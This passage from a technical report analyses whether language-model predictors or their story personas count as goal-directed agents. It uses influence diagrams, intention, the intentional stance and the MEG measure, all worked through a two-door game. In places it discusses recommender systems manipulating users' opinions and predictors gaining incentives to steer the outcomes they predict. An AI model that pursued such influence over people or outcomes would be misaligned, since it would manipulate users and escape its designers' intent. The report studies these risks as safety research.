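| Decision | Probabilities for the next word | Which door to open |
| Observation | The text so far | The key's location |
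| Utility | ln p for the word in the document | 1 with the key, 0 without it |
| Path to the utility | Prediction → score | Door → getting the key → utility |
| Incentive to control whether she gets the key | No | Yes |

Mira has an incentive to control whether she gets the key. If the key is behind the left door, her optimal policy is to open that door, which gives a utility of 1. If the outcome were instead the one that follows from opening the right door, with everything else unchanged, her utility would be 0. Ned has the same diagram with the utilities reversed, so he also has an incentive to control whether he gets the key. If the left door creaks, neither character has an incentive to control the creak, because it doesn't affect their utility. They also have no incentive to move the key, because in this game the choice of door can't affect where it is.

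The definition refers to optimal policies, so Mira's incentive is the same whether she opens the wrong door one time in five, as she does, or chooses by flipping a coin.

The same position in the text is a decision in both diagrams. The predictor decides on the probabilities 0.8 and 0.2, and Mira decides on the word that the program draws using them. The predictor's decision is therefore Mira's policy for that location of the key. Mira would do best if this policy gave the key's door a probability of 1, but the predictor scores best at 0.8.

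*Modeling AGI Safety Frameworks with Causal Influence Diagrams* (Everitt, Kumar and colleagues, 2019) draws supervised learning the same way as the predictor here, with no arrow from the system's answer to the correct answer. *How LLMs are and are not myopic* (janus, 2023) applies that diagram to language models and calls pre-training on human text "consequence-blind". A predictor trained on stories about ambitious people will write power-seeking actions, but janus points out that these actions seek power for the character, not the predictor.

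### Anticipating the future without steering it

A predictor may still need to think about the future. For example, it can better predict a strong chess player's next move by working out how the opponent would reply. But pre-training does not reward the predictor for making the future easier to predict.

Suppose that the stories in the two-door game continue after the choice. The left door always leads to the same ending, and the right door leads to one of eight equally likely endings, which adds ln 8, or about 2.08, to the loss. When the key is on the right, Mira goes right 80% of the time, so the average loss on the endings is about 1.66. The predictor can't reduce this loss by giving "left" a probability of 0.9, because the document continues as its author wrote it. Doing so would only raise the loss on Mira's choice from 0.50 to 1.86. If the document instead continued from the predictor's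 own word, the same change would reduce the average loss on the endings to about 0.21.

The design of current language models complicates this picture slightly, because training also adjusts the intermediate results that a model stores for each token to improve later predictions. For example, a model that reads "The Eiffel Tower" starts to retrieve the tower's location, although the next word is probably "is". janus describes informal experiments with models of 117 million to 1.5 billion parameters in which training could not adjust earlier calculations to help later ones. This did little harm to the smallest model's performance, but the harm grew with model size. A model may therefore give up some accuracy on one word to predict later ones better, but it does so by using its limited computation differently, without changing the words it has to predict.

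### What the diagrams take for granted

We cannot use the graphical test to determine whether the predictor or Mira is the agent, because the test takes the decisions and utilities as given, and a modeller can label almost anything as one or the other. If we label the size of the rock in the pipe as a decision and the dryness of the floor as a utility, there is a path from one to the other, so by this test the rock has an incentive to stop the water. The test shows only that if one variable is an agent's decision and another is its utility, the agent would gain by controlling the variables in between.

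Everitt and colleagues (2019) treat a system as an agent whenever doing so predicts its behaviour well, and they note that the modeller has some choice about which parts of a system to treat this way. The two diagrams of the game are therefore compatible. To choose between them, or to accept both, we need another test, such as the adaptation criterion.

The diagrams also leave out how strong an incentive is. As *Agent Incentives* acknowledges, they show which variables influence each other but not how strongly. The diagram is the same for a character who would give up everything for the key and one who slightly prefers to have it.

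A more serious limitation is that the predictor's diagram describes only training. When somebody uses the trained model, no document contains the right answer, so there is no score. The prediction also starts to have effects, because the word drawn from it determines Mira's door and the rest of the story, and a reader may act on the text. There is now a path from the prediction to the key, and perhaps to the world outside the text, but no utility at the end of it, so the predictor has no incentive to use its influence.

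The 2019 paper calls such a system's utility "a kind of fiction", because after training the system runs with fixed parameters and receives no reward. The paper argues that the fiction is still useful because the system keeps acting as if it were maximising its training reward. A supervised learner would then keep answering as if its answers did not affect the truth, even when they do.

This is a claim about how training generalises, so the diagram cannot guarantee it. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) points out that when a model is trained on historical text, its own predictions never influenced that text. Training therefore did not encourage the model to take such influence into account, but it also did not teach the model what to do once it has influence. janus warns that a network may learn something other than what its training objective rewards. The missing path in the diagram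 is good evidence that pre-training does not reward a predictor for influencing the world, but weaker evidence about what the trained network would do if it recognised that it had influence.

Even in training, a predictor could have an incentive to influence the world if its predictions affect the text on which they are scored. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026) describes this effect as a change in the data caused by a model's own predictions. In an example from the 2019 paper, a trusted system predicts that a company's shares will soon be worthless, the prediction drives the company into bankruptcy, and the system gets a perfect score. *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* (Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues, 2023) explains that the usual scoring rules reward honest predictions only if the predictions cannot influence the outcome. *Joint Scoring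 Rules* (Hudson, 2024) shows that when predictions can influence the outcome, these rules also reward making it more predictable. In the two-door game, the lowest possible average loss is 0.50 if Mira chooses the key's door 80% of the time but only 0.33 if she does so 90% of the time, so a predictor that could make the Miras of future stories more consistent would score better. Language models already affect the text that trains their successors. *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (Visokay, Pan and colleagues, 2026) estimates that about 24% of crawlable web pages contained AI-generated or AI-edited text in August 2026. However, ordinary training scores each new model on text that exists before its training begins, and does not adjust the model for the effects of its predictions on later text. According to Hudson, the incentive could arise in other ways, for example if developers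 or markets select among whole models, or if a model searches for the prediction with the highest expected score.

Reinforcement learning can create a path without such a detour. If developers reward the model whenever the character gets the key, the sampled word affects the outcome, which affects the reward. The diagram of the predictor and its training process then has the same path through the key as Mira's diagram.

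### One diagram with two meanings

The arrows can mislead even when the modeller has chosen the right decisions and utilities. To stop the recommender from manipulating its users, Everitt and colleagues suggested rewarding it for the clicks that a separate model predicts from the user's original opinions, instead of for real clicks. The user's changed opinions would then no longer affect the utility, so the path through them would disappear. The system would still have an incentive to show interesting posts, because these raise the predicted clicks.

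Kenton and colleagues found that this diagram supports opposite conclusions, depending on where the model of the user comes from. If the designers fit that model to past behaviour, the recommender's policy adapts to how its posts influence people. Kenton and colleagues interpret this as goal-directed influence, although no path in the diagram runs through people's changed opinions.

Suppose instead that the model predicts how the original user would respond to each post if that post were the only one shown. A change in how easily posts sway people would not affect these predictions, so the system would have no reason to respond to it. *Agent Incentives* asks for this second kind of model, but only in the text. The diagram looks the same for both kinds of model, which is why Kenton and colleagues trust such diagrams only when the mechanisms of non-decisions do not depend on other mechanisms.

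The predictor's diagram of the two-door game fails this condition. It treats the author's next word as a chance variable, but that word's mechanism changes when authors write about a swap that Mira knows about. Retraining then changes the predictions too. The predictor's policy therefore depends on how a character can get the key, although no path leads from its prediction to the key.

This case is less worrying than the recommender's, because a recommender's posts change people's opinions, while a prediction in pre-training changes nothing in the document. The dependence exists because the authors wrote about somebody who wants the key. A modeller can represent this in the diagram by marking the next word as a decision too, with Mira's success as its utility. The dependence then no longer violates the condition, because it leads into the mechanism of a decision. But the diagram now contains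 two agents: a predictor that tries to match Mira's choice, and Mira, who tries to get the key.

The test in *Agent Incentives* covers only one decision, but we can apply it to each agent in turn while holding the other's policy fixed. In pre-training, this gives the same answers as before. Kenton and colleagues warn that single-agent tests can miss influence that several agents exert together. This limitation matters more when the model is in use, because Mira's word then comes from the predictor's probabilities.

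### Intentions and instrumental goals

An incentive depends on what an agent would gain under an optimal policy, and the agent may fail to act on it. Intention, as Ward and colleagues define it, depends on the agent's reason for the policy it actually follows. Mira's usual policy gets her the key 80% of the time, and she would never get it if she always opened the other door. But if she were guaranteed the key in every case where her usual policy would have won it, always opening the other door would do just as well, with an expected utility of 0.8. Getting the key is therefore her reason for choosing as she does, so she intends it.

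Despite this difference, the graphical test is the same. Ward and colleagues prove that an agent can intend an outcome only if a directed path runs from its decision through that outcome to its utility. Mira can intend to get the key, but the predictor cannot intend that outcome because the diagram of pre-training has no such path for the predictor.

Intention also depends on what the agent believes. Ward and colleagues use an old philosophical example in which Louis, on his way to kill his uncle, accidentally runs over a pedestrian who turns out to be the uncle. Louis did not intend this, because he believed the pedestrian was somebody else. The predictor and the persona can differ in their beliefs as well as their goals. For example, after retraining on stories with a secret swap, a model predicts that Mira will usually fail when she opens the door she believes hides the key, but she opens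 it in order to succeed. We have to use her beliefs about the doors to describe her intention correctly, even though the same weights also encode the truth.

The definition covers intermediate steps, which AI safety researchers call *instrumental goals*. In a variation on their banana test, Ward and colleagues told GPT-4 that the user would say "banana" only after saying "monkey", and asked it to write out its reasoning. The model wrote that it first had to get the user to say "monkey", and it hinted at a fruit that monkeys like. After the user said "monkey", it moved on to "banana". In the corresponding diagram, a path runs from the model's message through the user's reply to a utility for the word "banana". That utility comes from a sentence in the prompt, so this intention also belongs to the persona.

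Another of their tests used no such instruction. A user who feared a heart attack asked whether to chew some aspirin, and GPT-4 told them to call for emergency help and not to treat themselves. When the user added that an ambulance was on its way, the model recommended the aspirin. By the definition, it had intended the user to get medical help. Ward and colleagues attribute this intention to the fine-tuning that made GPT-4 helpful and harmless. The goal still belongs to a character, the Assistant, but it comes from the weights, so deleting a sentence from the prompt would not remove it.

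## Agents as systems whose behaviour a goal predicts

Applying the adaptation criterion requires experiments on the world around a system, and reading incentives from an influence diagram requires labelling the decisions and utilities first. People usually attribute goals more simply, by supposing that someone wants something and checking whether this predicts what that person does. Several researchers have turned this into a calculation. For a language model, the result depends on whether we apply it to the persona or the predictor, and on what we allow the goal to be about.

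### The intentional stance

The idea comes from the philosopher Daniel Dennett, whose *Intentional Systems* (1971) described three ways to predict a chess computer's next move. From the *physical stance*, an observer traces the electrical activity through the machine. From the *design stance*, the observer follows the program and assumes that it runs properly. From the *intentional stance*, the observer works out the most rational move, given the position and the goal of winning, and predicts that the computer will make it. The best chess programs of 1971 were too complex for even their designers to predict from the design stance, so a human opponent's best hope was to use the intentional stance.

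In *True Believers*, Dennett (1981) set out the procedure in more detail. We treat a thing as a rational agent, work out what it ought to believe given its situation, and then what it ought to want. We predict that it will act on those beliefs to get what it wants. In the two-door game, Mira wants the key and learns from the text which door it is behind, so we predict that she will open that door. We are right four times out of five, and we don't need to know anything about the network's weights.

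The obvious worry is that the intentional stance works for everything. Dennett's example is a lectern described as believing that it stands at the centre of the civilised world and wanting to stay there. The stance correctly predicts that the lectern will not move, but it gives us no new predictive power, because we already knew that and chose the belief and desire to fit.

Dennett holds that we are free to adopt the stance or not, but that its success or failure is an objective fact. He imagines Martians who can predict every particle in a stockbroker's body. They would still miss a real pattern if they did not see that many different finger movements would have placed the same order for shares. Similarly, an engineer could compute Mira's next word from the weights without attributing a goal to her, and miss that one goal explains her choices in many differently worded stories. Dennett adds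 that one such pattern does not exclude another. The stance could therefore work for both Mira and the predictor.

### Agents and devices

Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, turned the choice of stance into a question of probability. A *device* hypothesis describes a system as a mapping from inputs to outputs, such as "if there is a wall in front, turn right". An *agent* hypothesis consists of a goal and an error rate, and it predicts that the system will take the best action for the goal except when it makes an error. The observer starts with equal confidence in the two kinds of hypothesis and applies Bayes' rule:

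P(agent | behaviour) = A / (A + D)

Here A is the average probability that the agent hypotheses assign to the observed behaviour, and D is the corresponding average for the device hypotheses. The averaging penalises flexibility, because a set of hypotheses that could fit almost any behaviour has to spread its probability over many behaviours and so assigns little to the one that occurs.

A falling stone is a device by this standard, because Newton's laws predict its curved path and a desire to reach the ground does not. A thermostat is a borderline case, because the rule "heat when the room is cold" is about as simple as the goal "keep the room near the set temperature". The intentional stance strongly suits the policy network of AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game go, because the goal of winning is easy to state, while a description of the network as a device is a long list of apparently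 arbitrary weights.

AlphaGo's network shows how this approach differs from the adaptation criterion. After training, the network is a fixed function, so it would keep playing ordinary go even if someone secretly changed the rules. Kenton and colleagues would generally not count such a policy as an agent without its training process. Orseau and colleagues can count it as one, because they ask only which description predicts its moves better.

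They tested the method on a triangle that moves around a small grid with walls and four coloured balloons. The agent hypotheses were that the triangle wanted to reach one of the balloons. The device hypotheses were that each move depended on the previous move and on what was directly in front of the triangle. The table gives the negative logarithm of each average probability, so a lower number means a better prediction.

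| Path of the triangle | Device | Agent | Better description |
|---|---|---|---|
| In circles for 25 steps | 18.0 | 37.5 | Device |
| Along the walls, turning when it meets one | 20.1 | 45.6 | Device |
| Straight to a balloon | 18.2 | 11.3 | Agent |
| To a balloon in 66 steps, when 36 would do | 83.5 | 72.0 | Agent |
| Towards one balloon, then towards another | 64.5 | 30.3 | Agent |
| At random for 100 steps | 141.6 | 144.1 | Device, with probability 0.92 |

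A simple reaction explains the path of the second triangle, so we don't need to attribute to it the goal of avoiding walls. The triangle that changes balloons counts as an agent only if the hypotheses allow goals to change. With a single fixed goal, its agent score would be 92.1 and the device description would score better. Something similar happens when we attribute a single goal to a predictor whose characters have different goals.

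Orseau and colleagues call the result a subjective probability because it also depends on what the observer knows and can compute. If the device hypotheses include every possible program, one of those programs can contain a general procedure for pursuing goals, and describing an agent as a device then makes the description longer only by the fixed length of that procedure. To keep the two descriptions distinguishable, Orseau and colleagues suggest also penalising programs for the time they take to run.

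### Two objections

Kenton and colleagues have two objections to this approach. The first is that a goal cannot simplify the description of a system with only a few possible behaviours, because the description is already short.

The two-door game illustrates this. The calculations for the game in this section are this report's own. Suppose Mira plays ten rounds, five with the key on each side, and opens the door with the key in four of each five. The device hypotheses have a separate choice frequency for each location of the key, while the agent hypotheses have a goal (getting or avoiding the key) and a single error rate. If every frequency and error rate is equally likely at the start, the agent hypotheses give her choices an average probability of 1/495 and the device hypotheses give them 1/900. The probability that she is an agent is then only 0.65, and after a hundred rounds with the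 same success rate it is still only 0.84. It rises slowly because the device description needs only one more number than the agent description.

The second objection is that a system can pass by accident, because the method uses only its actual behaviour. The goal of stopping the water perfectly predicts the position of the rock in the pipe. A character could pass in the same way. Suppose Lena simply likes left-hand doors and opens the left door 80% of the time, wherever the key is. In a set of stories where the key is always on the left, her choices look the same as Mira's. More varied stories would reveal the difference, but the method does not require the observer to collect them. The adaptation criterion does, because it depends on what Lena would do if the key or the doors were different.

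### Maximum entropy goal-directedness

*Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) replaced the choice between agent and device with a measure of degree, *maximum entropy goal-directedness* (MEG). MEG measures how much better than chance a goal predicts a system's behaviour.

To calculate it, we first need to know what behaviour a goal predicts. Perfect behaviour would be too strict a prediction, because a clumsy agent also has goals. MacDermott and colleagues therefore consider every level of expected utility that the system could achieve. For each level, they take the policy that achieves it and is otherwise as random as possible, which is the policy with *maximum entropy*. This assumes nothing about the system beyond its goal and its level of success. They then choose the level whose policy best predicts the actual behaviour, and subtract the score of a uniformly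 random guess:

MEG_U(π) = max over π′ of E_π [ Σ_D ( ln π′(D | observations) − ln(1/n_D) ) ]

Here π is the system's actual policy, U is the hypothesised utility function, and π′ ranges over the maximum entropy policies for U. The sum covers all decisions D, and n_D is the number of options for decision D.

When there is a single decision, each maximum entropy policy gives an option d a probability proportional to exp(β × the expected utility of d). The number β is the *rationality parameter*. At β = 0 every option is equally likely, and as β grows the probability concentrates on the best option. When β is negative, the worst option is the most likely.

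The main example is again a mouse, but this one sees whether the cheese is on the left or the right and moves without slipping. Its utility is +1 if it gets the cheese and −1 if it doesn't. Suppose it goes towards the cheese with probability 0.8. The best-fitting policy has β = ln 2, because exp(ln 2) = 2, exp(−ln 2) = 0.5, and 2/(2 + 0.5) = 0.8. This policy gives the mouse's moves an average log probability of 0.8 ln 0.8 + 0.2 ln 0.2, or −0.50. Random guessing gives ln 0.5, or −0.69, so MEG is −0.50 − (−0.69) = 0.19. If the mouse always goes to the cheese, the best prediction is certain and has a log probability of 0, so MEG rises to 0.69.

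We can read these numbers as evidence for a goal-directed policy over a random one. A MEG of 0.19 means that each observed move multiplies the odds in favour of the goal-directed policy by about 1.2 on average, so twenty typical moves multiply them by nearly 50.

### What the theorems guarantee

MacDermott and colleagues prove that the scale of the utility function makes no difference. If we measure the mouse's utility in units half as large, every utility doubles, the best β halves, and the predictions stay the same. So we can use Mira's original utilities of 1 and 0. Her β is then ln 4, and she also scores 0.19.

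They also prove that MEG lies between zero and the sum of ln n_D over all decisions. A random policy scores zero, and a policy reaches the maximum if it is uniquely best or uniquely worst for the goal. Ned, who gets the key 20% of the time, therefore scores 0.19 towards the key, the same as Mira, but with β = −ln 4. MacDermott and colleagues consider making the score negative for systems that do worse than chance, which would give Ned −0.19, but they keep the unsigned version for simplicity. The unsigned score still reflects that Ned's failure to get the key is not accidental, since MEG is about whether a result is likely to be an accident.

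A further theorem is that a system can't be goal-directed towards anything its decisions don't affect. If no decision affects the utility, every policy achieves the same expected utility. The most random of these policies is a uniform guess, so MEG is zero.

MacDermott and colleagues themselves warn that a lack of evidence for a goal, such as a MEG of zero, need not mean that the goal is absent. In *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, Rajcic and Søgaard (2025) argue that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively. They imagine a mouse that may be looking for cheese in a grid that has none. Every route is equally good, so MEG towards the cheese is zero whether the mouse is searching or wandering. Likewise, if neither door hides the key, Mira scores zero however eagerly she looks for it.

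Another of their theorems shows that if a decision affects a distant result only through some earlier variables, the system scores at least as high towards those variables as towards the result. Suppose that the key opens a chest which contains treasure half of the time. A desire for the treasure predicts the same choices as a desire for the key, so Mira scores 0.19 towards both. An evaluator can therefore find evidence of a long-term goal without waiting for the distant result, but can't always tell from the score which of the two the character ultimately wants. More generally, *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) points out that behaviour is enough to identify a goal only under strong assumptions that language-model agents are unlikely to meet.

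### Broad goals and accidental success

The exact utility function is often unknown. The modeller can then choose one or more *target variables* and define MEG as the highest score for any utility function over them. If the only target variable is whether a character gets the key, only three kinds of utility function matter: those that favour getting it, those that favour not getting it, and those that are indifferent.

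An experiment by MacDermott and colleagues shows how this search can arrive at the wrong goal. An agent had to cross a small grid beside a cliff to reach a goal square. The researchers widened the goal from one square to four and measured the MEG of the best policy for each version. MEG towards the true goal fell from 37.8 with one square to 18.9 with four, because an easier goal gives weaker evidence of deliberate pursuit. When the search could choose any utility function over the agent's location, the score stayed between 32 and 36. The agent always went to the nearest goal squares, so a narrower goal predicted its path better than the true one did. Similarly, a character who wants any metal object would appear to want keys if the only metal object in its stories were a key.

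Under MEG, mistakes also weaken the evidence for a goal, whatever their cause. *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models* (2025) introduces a later measure that compares a system's performance with what its abilities would allow, so an agent that does its best with limited abilities can still count as fully goal-directed.

MacDermott and colleagues see several advantages in their measure, MEG, over the adaptation criterion. It gives a degree instead of a yes or no, and it doesn't require anyone to decide which variables are mechanisms. They show that the test in *Discovering Agents* finds an agent in the mouse example when the model includes mechanism variables and finds none when it leaves them out, although both models describe the same situation and have the same MEG.

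MEG describes behaviour only in the situations where somebody measured it, so it does not solve the problem of accidental success. For example, Lena scores 0.19 towards the key in stories where it is always on the left. MacDermott and colleagues suggest that measuring MEG under interventions might help, but leave this to future work.

Suppose that half of the stories in the swapped-doors example announce a swap. Mira adapts and gets the key 80% of the time in both halves, so her MEG is 0.19 over the whole set. Another character ignores the announcement and chooses as Mira does in the ordinary stories, even though after a swap each door yields what lies behind the other. This character gets the key 80% of the time in the ordinary stories and 20% of the time in the swapped ones, which is half of the time overall. The desire for the key then predicts the character's choices no better than a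 coin flip, so MEG is zero. But MEG counts reliable failure the same as reliable success, so on the swapped stories alone this character would score 0.19.

### Mira, Ned and the predictor

In these calculations the decision is the sampled word, "left" or "right", whether we treat it as Mira's choice or as the predictor's output. For Mira we count only the transcripts whose prompts contain her name, and for the predictor we count all of them.

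Suppose first that the target is only whether the character gets the key. A utility function over this target can't treat Mira and Ned differently, so the policy it predicts opens the key's door with the same probability p for both. Mira's tendency to get the key and Ned's tendency to avoid it cancel out, so the chosen door holds the key half of the time over both prompts. The average log probability is therefore 0.5 ln p + 0.5 ln(1 − p). This is highest at p = 0.5, which is a random guess, so MEG is zero.

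If the name in the prompt is also a target variable, the utility function can assign 1 to Mira with the key and to Ned without it, and 0 to the other two cases. With β = ln 4, the predicted policy gives the key's door a probability of 0.8 in Mira's stories and 0.2 in Ned's. These match the predictor's probabilities, so MEG is 0.19.

| Transcripts | Target variables | Best prediction for the key's door | MEG |
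|---|---|---|---|
| Mira's | Getting the key | 0.8 | 0.19 |
| Ned's | Getting the key | 0.2 | 0.19 |
| Both | Getting the key | 0.5 | 0 |
| Both | Getting the key, name in the prompt | 0.8 for Mira, 0.2 for Ned | 0.19 |

MacDermott and colleagues note that when an agent receives an instruction as part of its input, its goal-directedness becomes fully visible only if the instruction is among the target variables. The name in the prompt works like an instruction here, because it determines whether the key is something to get or to avoid.

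The zero in the third row depends on having equal numbers of prompts for Mira and Ned. If 90% of the prompts introduced Mira, the chosen door would hold the key 74% of the time, and the predictor would score 0.12 towards the key alone. The weights and the probabilities that the predictor gives for Mira and Ned would be the same. A user who mostly asks for stories about Mira could therefore find evidence of a single goal that another user of the same model would not.

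Adding the prompt to the target makes the hypothesis more flexible, and MEG does not penalise this flexibility. With a thousand characters, the utility function could contain a separate preference for each. It would predict the text well but look more like a list of characters than one agent's goal. Orseau and colleagues' method does penalise the extra flexibility, because a larger set of possible goals has to share the same total probability.

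All this applies to sampled text. In pre-training, the decision is the prediction itself, which can't affect the document. By the theorem about influence, the predictor's MEG towards the key is then zero, even if the name is also a target variable. Its MEG towards its training score is much higher. Suppose it can state any whole percentage from 1 to 99 for the key's door. A perfectly trained predictor always states the percentage with the highest expected score, which is 80% for Mira and 20% for Ned. By the theorem on bounds, its MEG is ln 99, or about 4.6. This is larger than Mira's partly because the predictor has 99 options and she has two, so it doesn't show that the predictor is more of an agent than Mira.

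### Goals about the model's own text

A badly chosen target can make almost any behaviour look goal-directed. Lena, who prefers the left door, scores zero for goal-directedness towards the key when it is equally often on either side. Adding the key's location to the target variables raises her score to 0.19. The location and the outcome together reveal which door she opened, so a utility function can express her preference for the left door by rewarding her for getting the key when it is on the left and for missing it when it is on the right.

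For a language model, the extreme case is a goal about the text it writes. Let p(token | text so far) be the predictor's probability for the next token, and define the utility of writing that token as

U = ln p(token | text so far)

With a rationality parameter of 1, the maximum entropy policy gives each token the probability

exp(ln p) / Σ exp(ln p) = p / 1 = p

The sum covers all possible next tokens, and their probabilities add up to 1. The policy this goal predicts is therefore the predictor itself.

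The result also holds for longer texts. A policy that plans ahead adds a term for the value of the tokens that could follow. Here that term is the logarithm of the sum of the next step's probabilities, which is ln 1 = 0 after every possible token. The predicted policy therefore matches the predictor at every step.

No hypothesis can predict the predictor's output better than the predictor's own probabilities do, so this goal achieves the highest possible MEG. The derivation uses only the fact that the model's probabilities add up to 1, so it works equally well for a model of stories, a model of weather reports and an untrained network with random weights.

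Like the pre-training score, this utility is a logarithm of p, but in training the document fixes the word and the predictor gains by improving its probabilities, whereas here the probabilities are fixed and the utility ranks the words that the model could write. A system that fully maximised this utility would always write the most likely word, and its Mira would never miss the key, so the match with the real predictor depends on the moderate value of β. *Probabilistic Modeling of Latent Agentic Substructures in Deep Neural Networks* (2025) uses ln p in a way that is closer to training, defining an agent's "epistemic utility" as the logarithm of the probability that the agent gave to what actually happened.

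Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues (2024) prove a related result in *From r to Q*, which studies a method for training models on human preferences without a separate reward model. They treat each token as an action and the text so far as the state, and show that any language model is then optimal for some reward function over tokens, if the standard of optimality also rewards keeping some randomness. They note that this reward function may not be smooth or well-behaved. The result helps them analyse how training changes a model, but it holds for every language model, so it can't be used to distinguish those that pursue goals from those that don't.

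MacDermott and colleagues make the same point about MEG. Any policy that always responds to the same situation in the same way has maximal goal-directedness towards its own actions, provided that the utility functions are flexible enough. They conclude that measuring a language model's goal-directedness towards its own text would not be very insightful. For example, in the two-door game, the sentence reporting whether Mira got the key follows with certainty from the key's location and the chosen door. If there are two possible reports, this sentence scores the maximum of 0.69 towards the model's own text, even though it is nobody's action, while Mira's choice scores only 0.19.

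The hypothesis fails for the same reason as treating Dennett's lectern as an agent. We can't write down the utility function without already knowing the probabilities it is supposed to predict. The hypothesis that Mira wants the key is better because it is short and we can state it before we see any of her choices.

To avoid the trivial result, MacDermott and colleagues leave a system's own actions out of the target variables, though they mention a penalty for complicated utility functions as an alternative. But a modeller who leaves out too much may miss the variable that the system pursues, and MEG will then be misleadingly low. A language model's actions are also harder to leave out than a mouse's, because when the predictor writes the whole story, the outcome is part of its text too. The modeller has to choose a summary of the text that captures some fact about the story's world, such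 as whether the character got the key, without recording every word.

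## How the choice of variables decides which level is the agent

With the same weights, the predictor gets a MEG score of zero towards the key when the target variables leave out the name in the prompt, and 0.19 when they include it. The adaptation criterion also depends on the modeller's choices. Kenton and colleagues state that the labels "decision" and "utility" are meaningful only relative to the variables in the model, and they call a choice of variables a *frame*. If a modeller leaves out a real utility but keeps the variables that directly influence it, the algorithm labels those variables as utilities. It also labels variables as decisions when the modeller keeps them but leaves out a real decision that directly influences them.

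### One thermometer, three answers

Kenton and colleagues illustrate this with the making of a thermometer. A blueprint determines what kind of thermometer the makers produce, and the thermometer determines whether the reading is correct. Three modellers study this process, each using a different set of variables.

| Variables in the model | Decision | Utility |
|---|---|---|
| Blueprint, thermometer, correctness of the reading | Blueprint | Correctness of the reading |
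| Thermometer, correctness of the reading | Thermometer | Correctness of the reading |
| Blueprint, thermometer | Blueprint | Thermometer |

In a model with all three variables, the designer would draw a different blueprint if people measured temperature on a different scale or if the makers read blueprints by a different convention. The thermometer is then only a step between the decision and the utility. If the model leaves out the blueprint, a change of scale seems to act on the thermometer itself, so the thermometer becomes the decision. If it leaves out the makers' reading, the blueprint seems to aim at a particular kind of thermometer.

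These answers are consistent because "the mechanism of the thermometer" means something different in each model. If the model includes the blueprint as a variable, the mechanism is how the makers turn a blueprint into an instrument, which a new scale does not change. Without that variable, the mechanism is which thermometer gets made, so a new scale changes it. Kenton and colleagues consider all three descriptions reasonable.

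A language model in training has the same structure, with the weights corresponding to the blueprint, the prediction to the thermometer, and the score to the correctness of the reading. A modeller who includes all three will label the weights as the decision and the score as the utility. If the modeller leaves out the weights, the prediction becomes the decision. Without the score, the prediction looks like the purpose of training. None of these models includes the key, so the modeller can't tell from them whether anybody wants it.

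### A diagram that hides an agent

Some descriptions are wrong, as Kenton and colleagues show with *actor-critic* learning, a form of reinforcement learning with two components. The critic estimates how much reward each possible action would bring. The actor uses these estimates to choose an action, which changes the state of the world, and the state determines the reward. The actor's utility is the critic's estimate for the action the actor took. The critic's utility is −(reward − estimate)², which is highest when that estimate is accurate.

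Suppose such a system plays the two-door game for a reward of 1 whenever it gets the key. With the key on the left, a trained critic estimates 1 for the left door and 0 for the right, and the actor goes left. If somebody swaps the doors and the system retrains, the estimates become 0 and 1, and the actor goes right. If they instead hold the critic's estimates fixed after the swap, the actor still goes left. The actor therefore responds to the doors only through the critic.

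The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano used this kind of system to question whether influence diagrams are reliable. A modeller might reasonably treat the critic as the only agent and the actor's action as a chance event. In the resulting diagram, the path from the critic's decision to its utility runs through the estimate but not the state or the reward, so the graphical test finds no incentive to influence either. Yet the system as a whole is clearly trying to get the reward.

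The faulty diagram has the same six variables as the correct one but the wrong labels. Experiments would expose the mistake, because the actor's policy adapts to the critic's. The test for incentives applies only to diagrams with one agent, and the correct diagram has two. Kenton and colleagues therefore also give a coarser diagram that leaves out the critic, with only the action, the state and the reward. It gives a better account of what the system does, because it has a single agent and the test now shows the expected incentives to influence the state and the reward.

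### Are predictor and persona like critic and actor?

Like the critic, the predictor outputs numbers and is scored in training on their accuracy, and a diagram of the predictor alone shows no incentive to control who gets the key. Mira resembles the actor because she makes the choice that affects the outcome. An analysis of the predictor alone could therefore miss goal-directed behaviour in the whole system, as the faulty diagram does.

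However, the two pairs use their numbers differently. The actor picks the action with the highest estimated reward, so a more accurate critic helps the system get more reward. The predictor estimates how often an author would write each word, not how good the result would be for anyone, so a more accurate predictor need not make Mira better at getting the key. The critic's score also depends on a reward that follows from the actor's action, while pre-training scores the predictor on documents that already exist.

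The coarser diagram also works less well for the language model. An actor-critic system has one reward, so merging the actor and critic gives one agent with one goal, but merging the predictor with its characters gives a system that seeks the key in Mira's stories and avoids it in Ned's. The two cases become much more alike if developers reward the model whenever the character gets the key, because the predictor's training and Mira's choice then serve the same goal.

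### Verdicts for the two-door game

The next table shows which agent the adaptation criterion and MEG identify in the two-door game for different choices of variables. "Door and key" stands for the key's location, the chosen door and whether the character gets the key. Influence diagrams have no column because the modeller has already decided what the agent is.

| Variables in the model | Adaptation criterion | MEG |
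|---|---|---|
| Next-token prediction and training score | Predictor with its training process | Predictor, towards its score |
| Door and key, in Mira's stories | Mira | Mira (0.19) |
| Door and key, in both characters' stories | None | None (0) |
| Door, key and full prompt | None, while the weights stay fixed | Predictor (0.19) |
| Weights, training text and training score | Predictor with its training process | Predictor with its training process, towards its score |

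In the third row, the algorithm finds neither character. When a prompt announces that somebody has swapped the doors, Mira's chance of choosing the door that would have given her the key before the swap falls from 0.8 to 0.2, and Ned's rises from 0.2 to 0.8. With equal numbers of stories about each, the average stays at 0.5, so the choice doesn't seem to respond to the swap. If 90% of the stories were about Mira, the average would fall from 0.74 to 0.26, and the algorithm would find an agent that cares about the key. Whether it finds an agent can therefore depend on which prompts people happen to write.

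The two criteria give different results in the fourth row. With the full prompt as a variable, an announcement is only a new input to an unchanged function, so under the adaptation criterion, there is no agent. MEG requires only that a goal predict the choices, and the goal of getting the key for Mira and avoiding it for Ned predicts them.

The result in the last row depends on including the score in the model. If the model contained only the training text and the weights, nothing would be downstream of the weights, so the adaptation criterion would identify no agent. Omitting the score can also lead the algorithm to identify the wrong goal. Suppose developers retrain the predictor on stories in which the characters know about a swap. In a model that contains only the door, the key and the prompt, the choice of door would respond to the rule for getting the key. The algorithm would label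 getting the key as the utility, although training rewards only accurate prediction.

### The four parts of a frame

An observer has to choose more than the variables. In *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*, Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025) start from a common definition in which an agent has a boundary, is the source of its own actions, has a goal, and adapts its behaviour to pursue that goal. They argue that checking each of these properties requires a prior commitment from the observer, and they call the four commitments together a *reference frame*.

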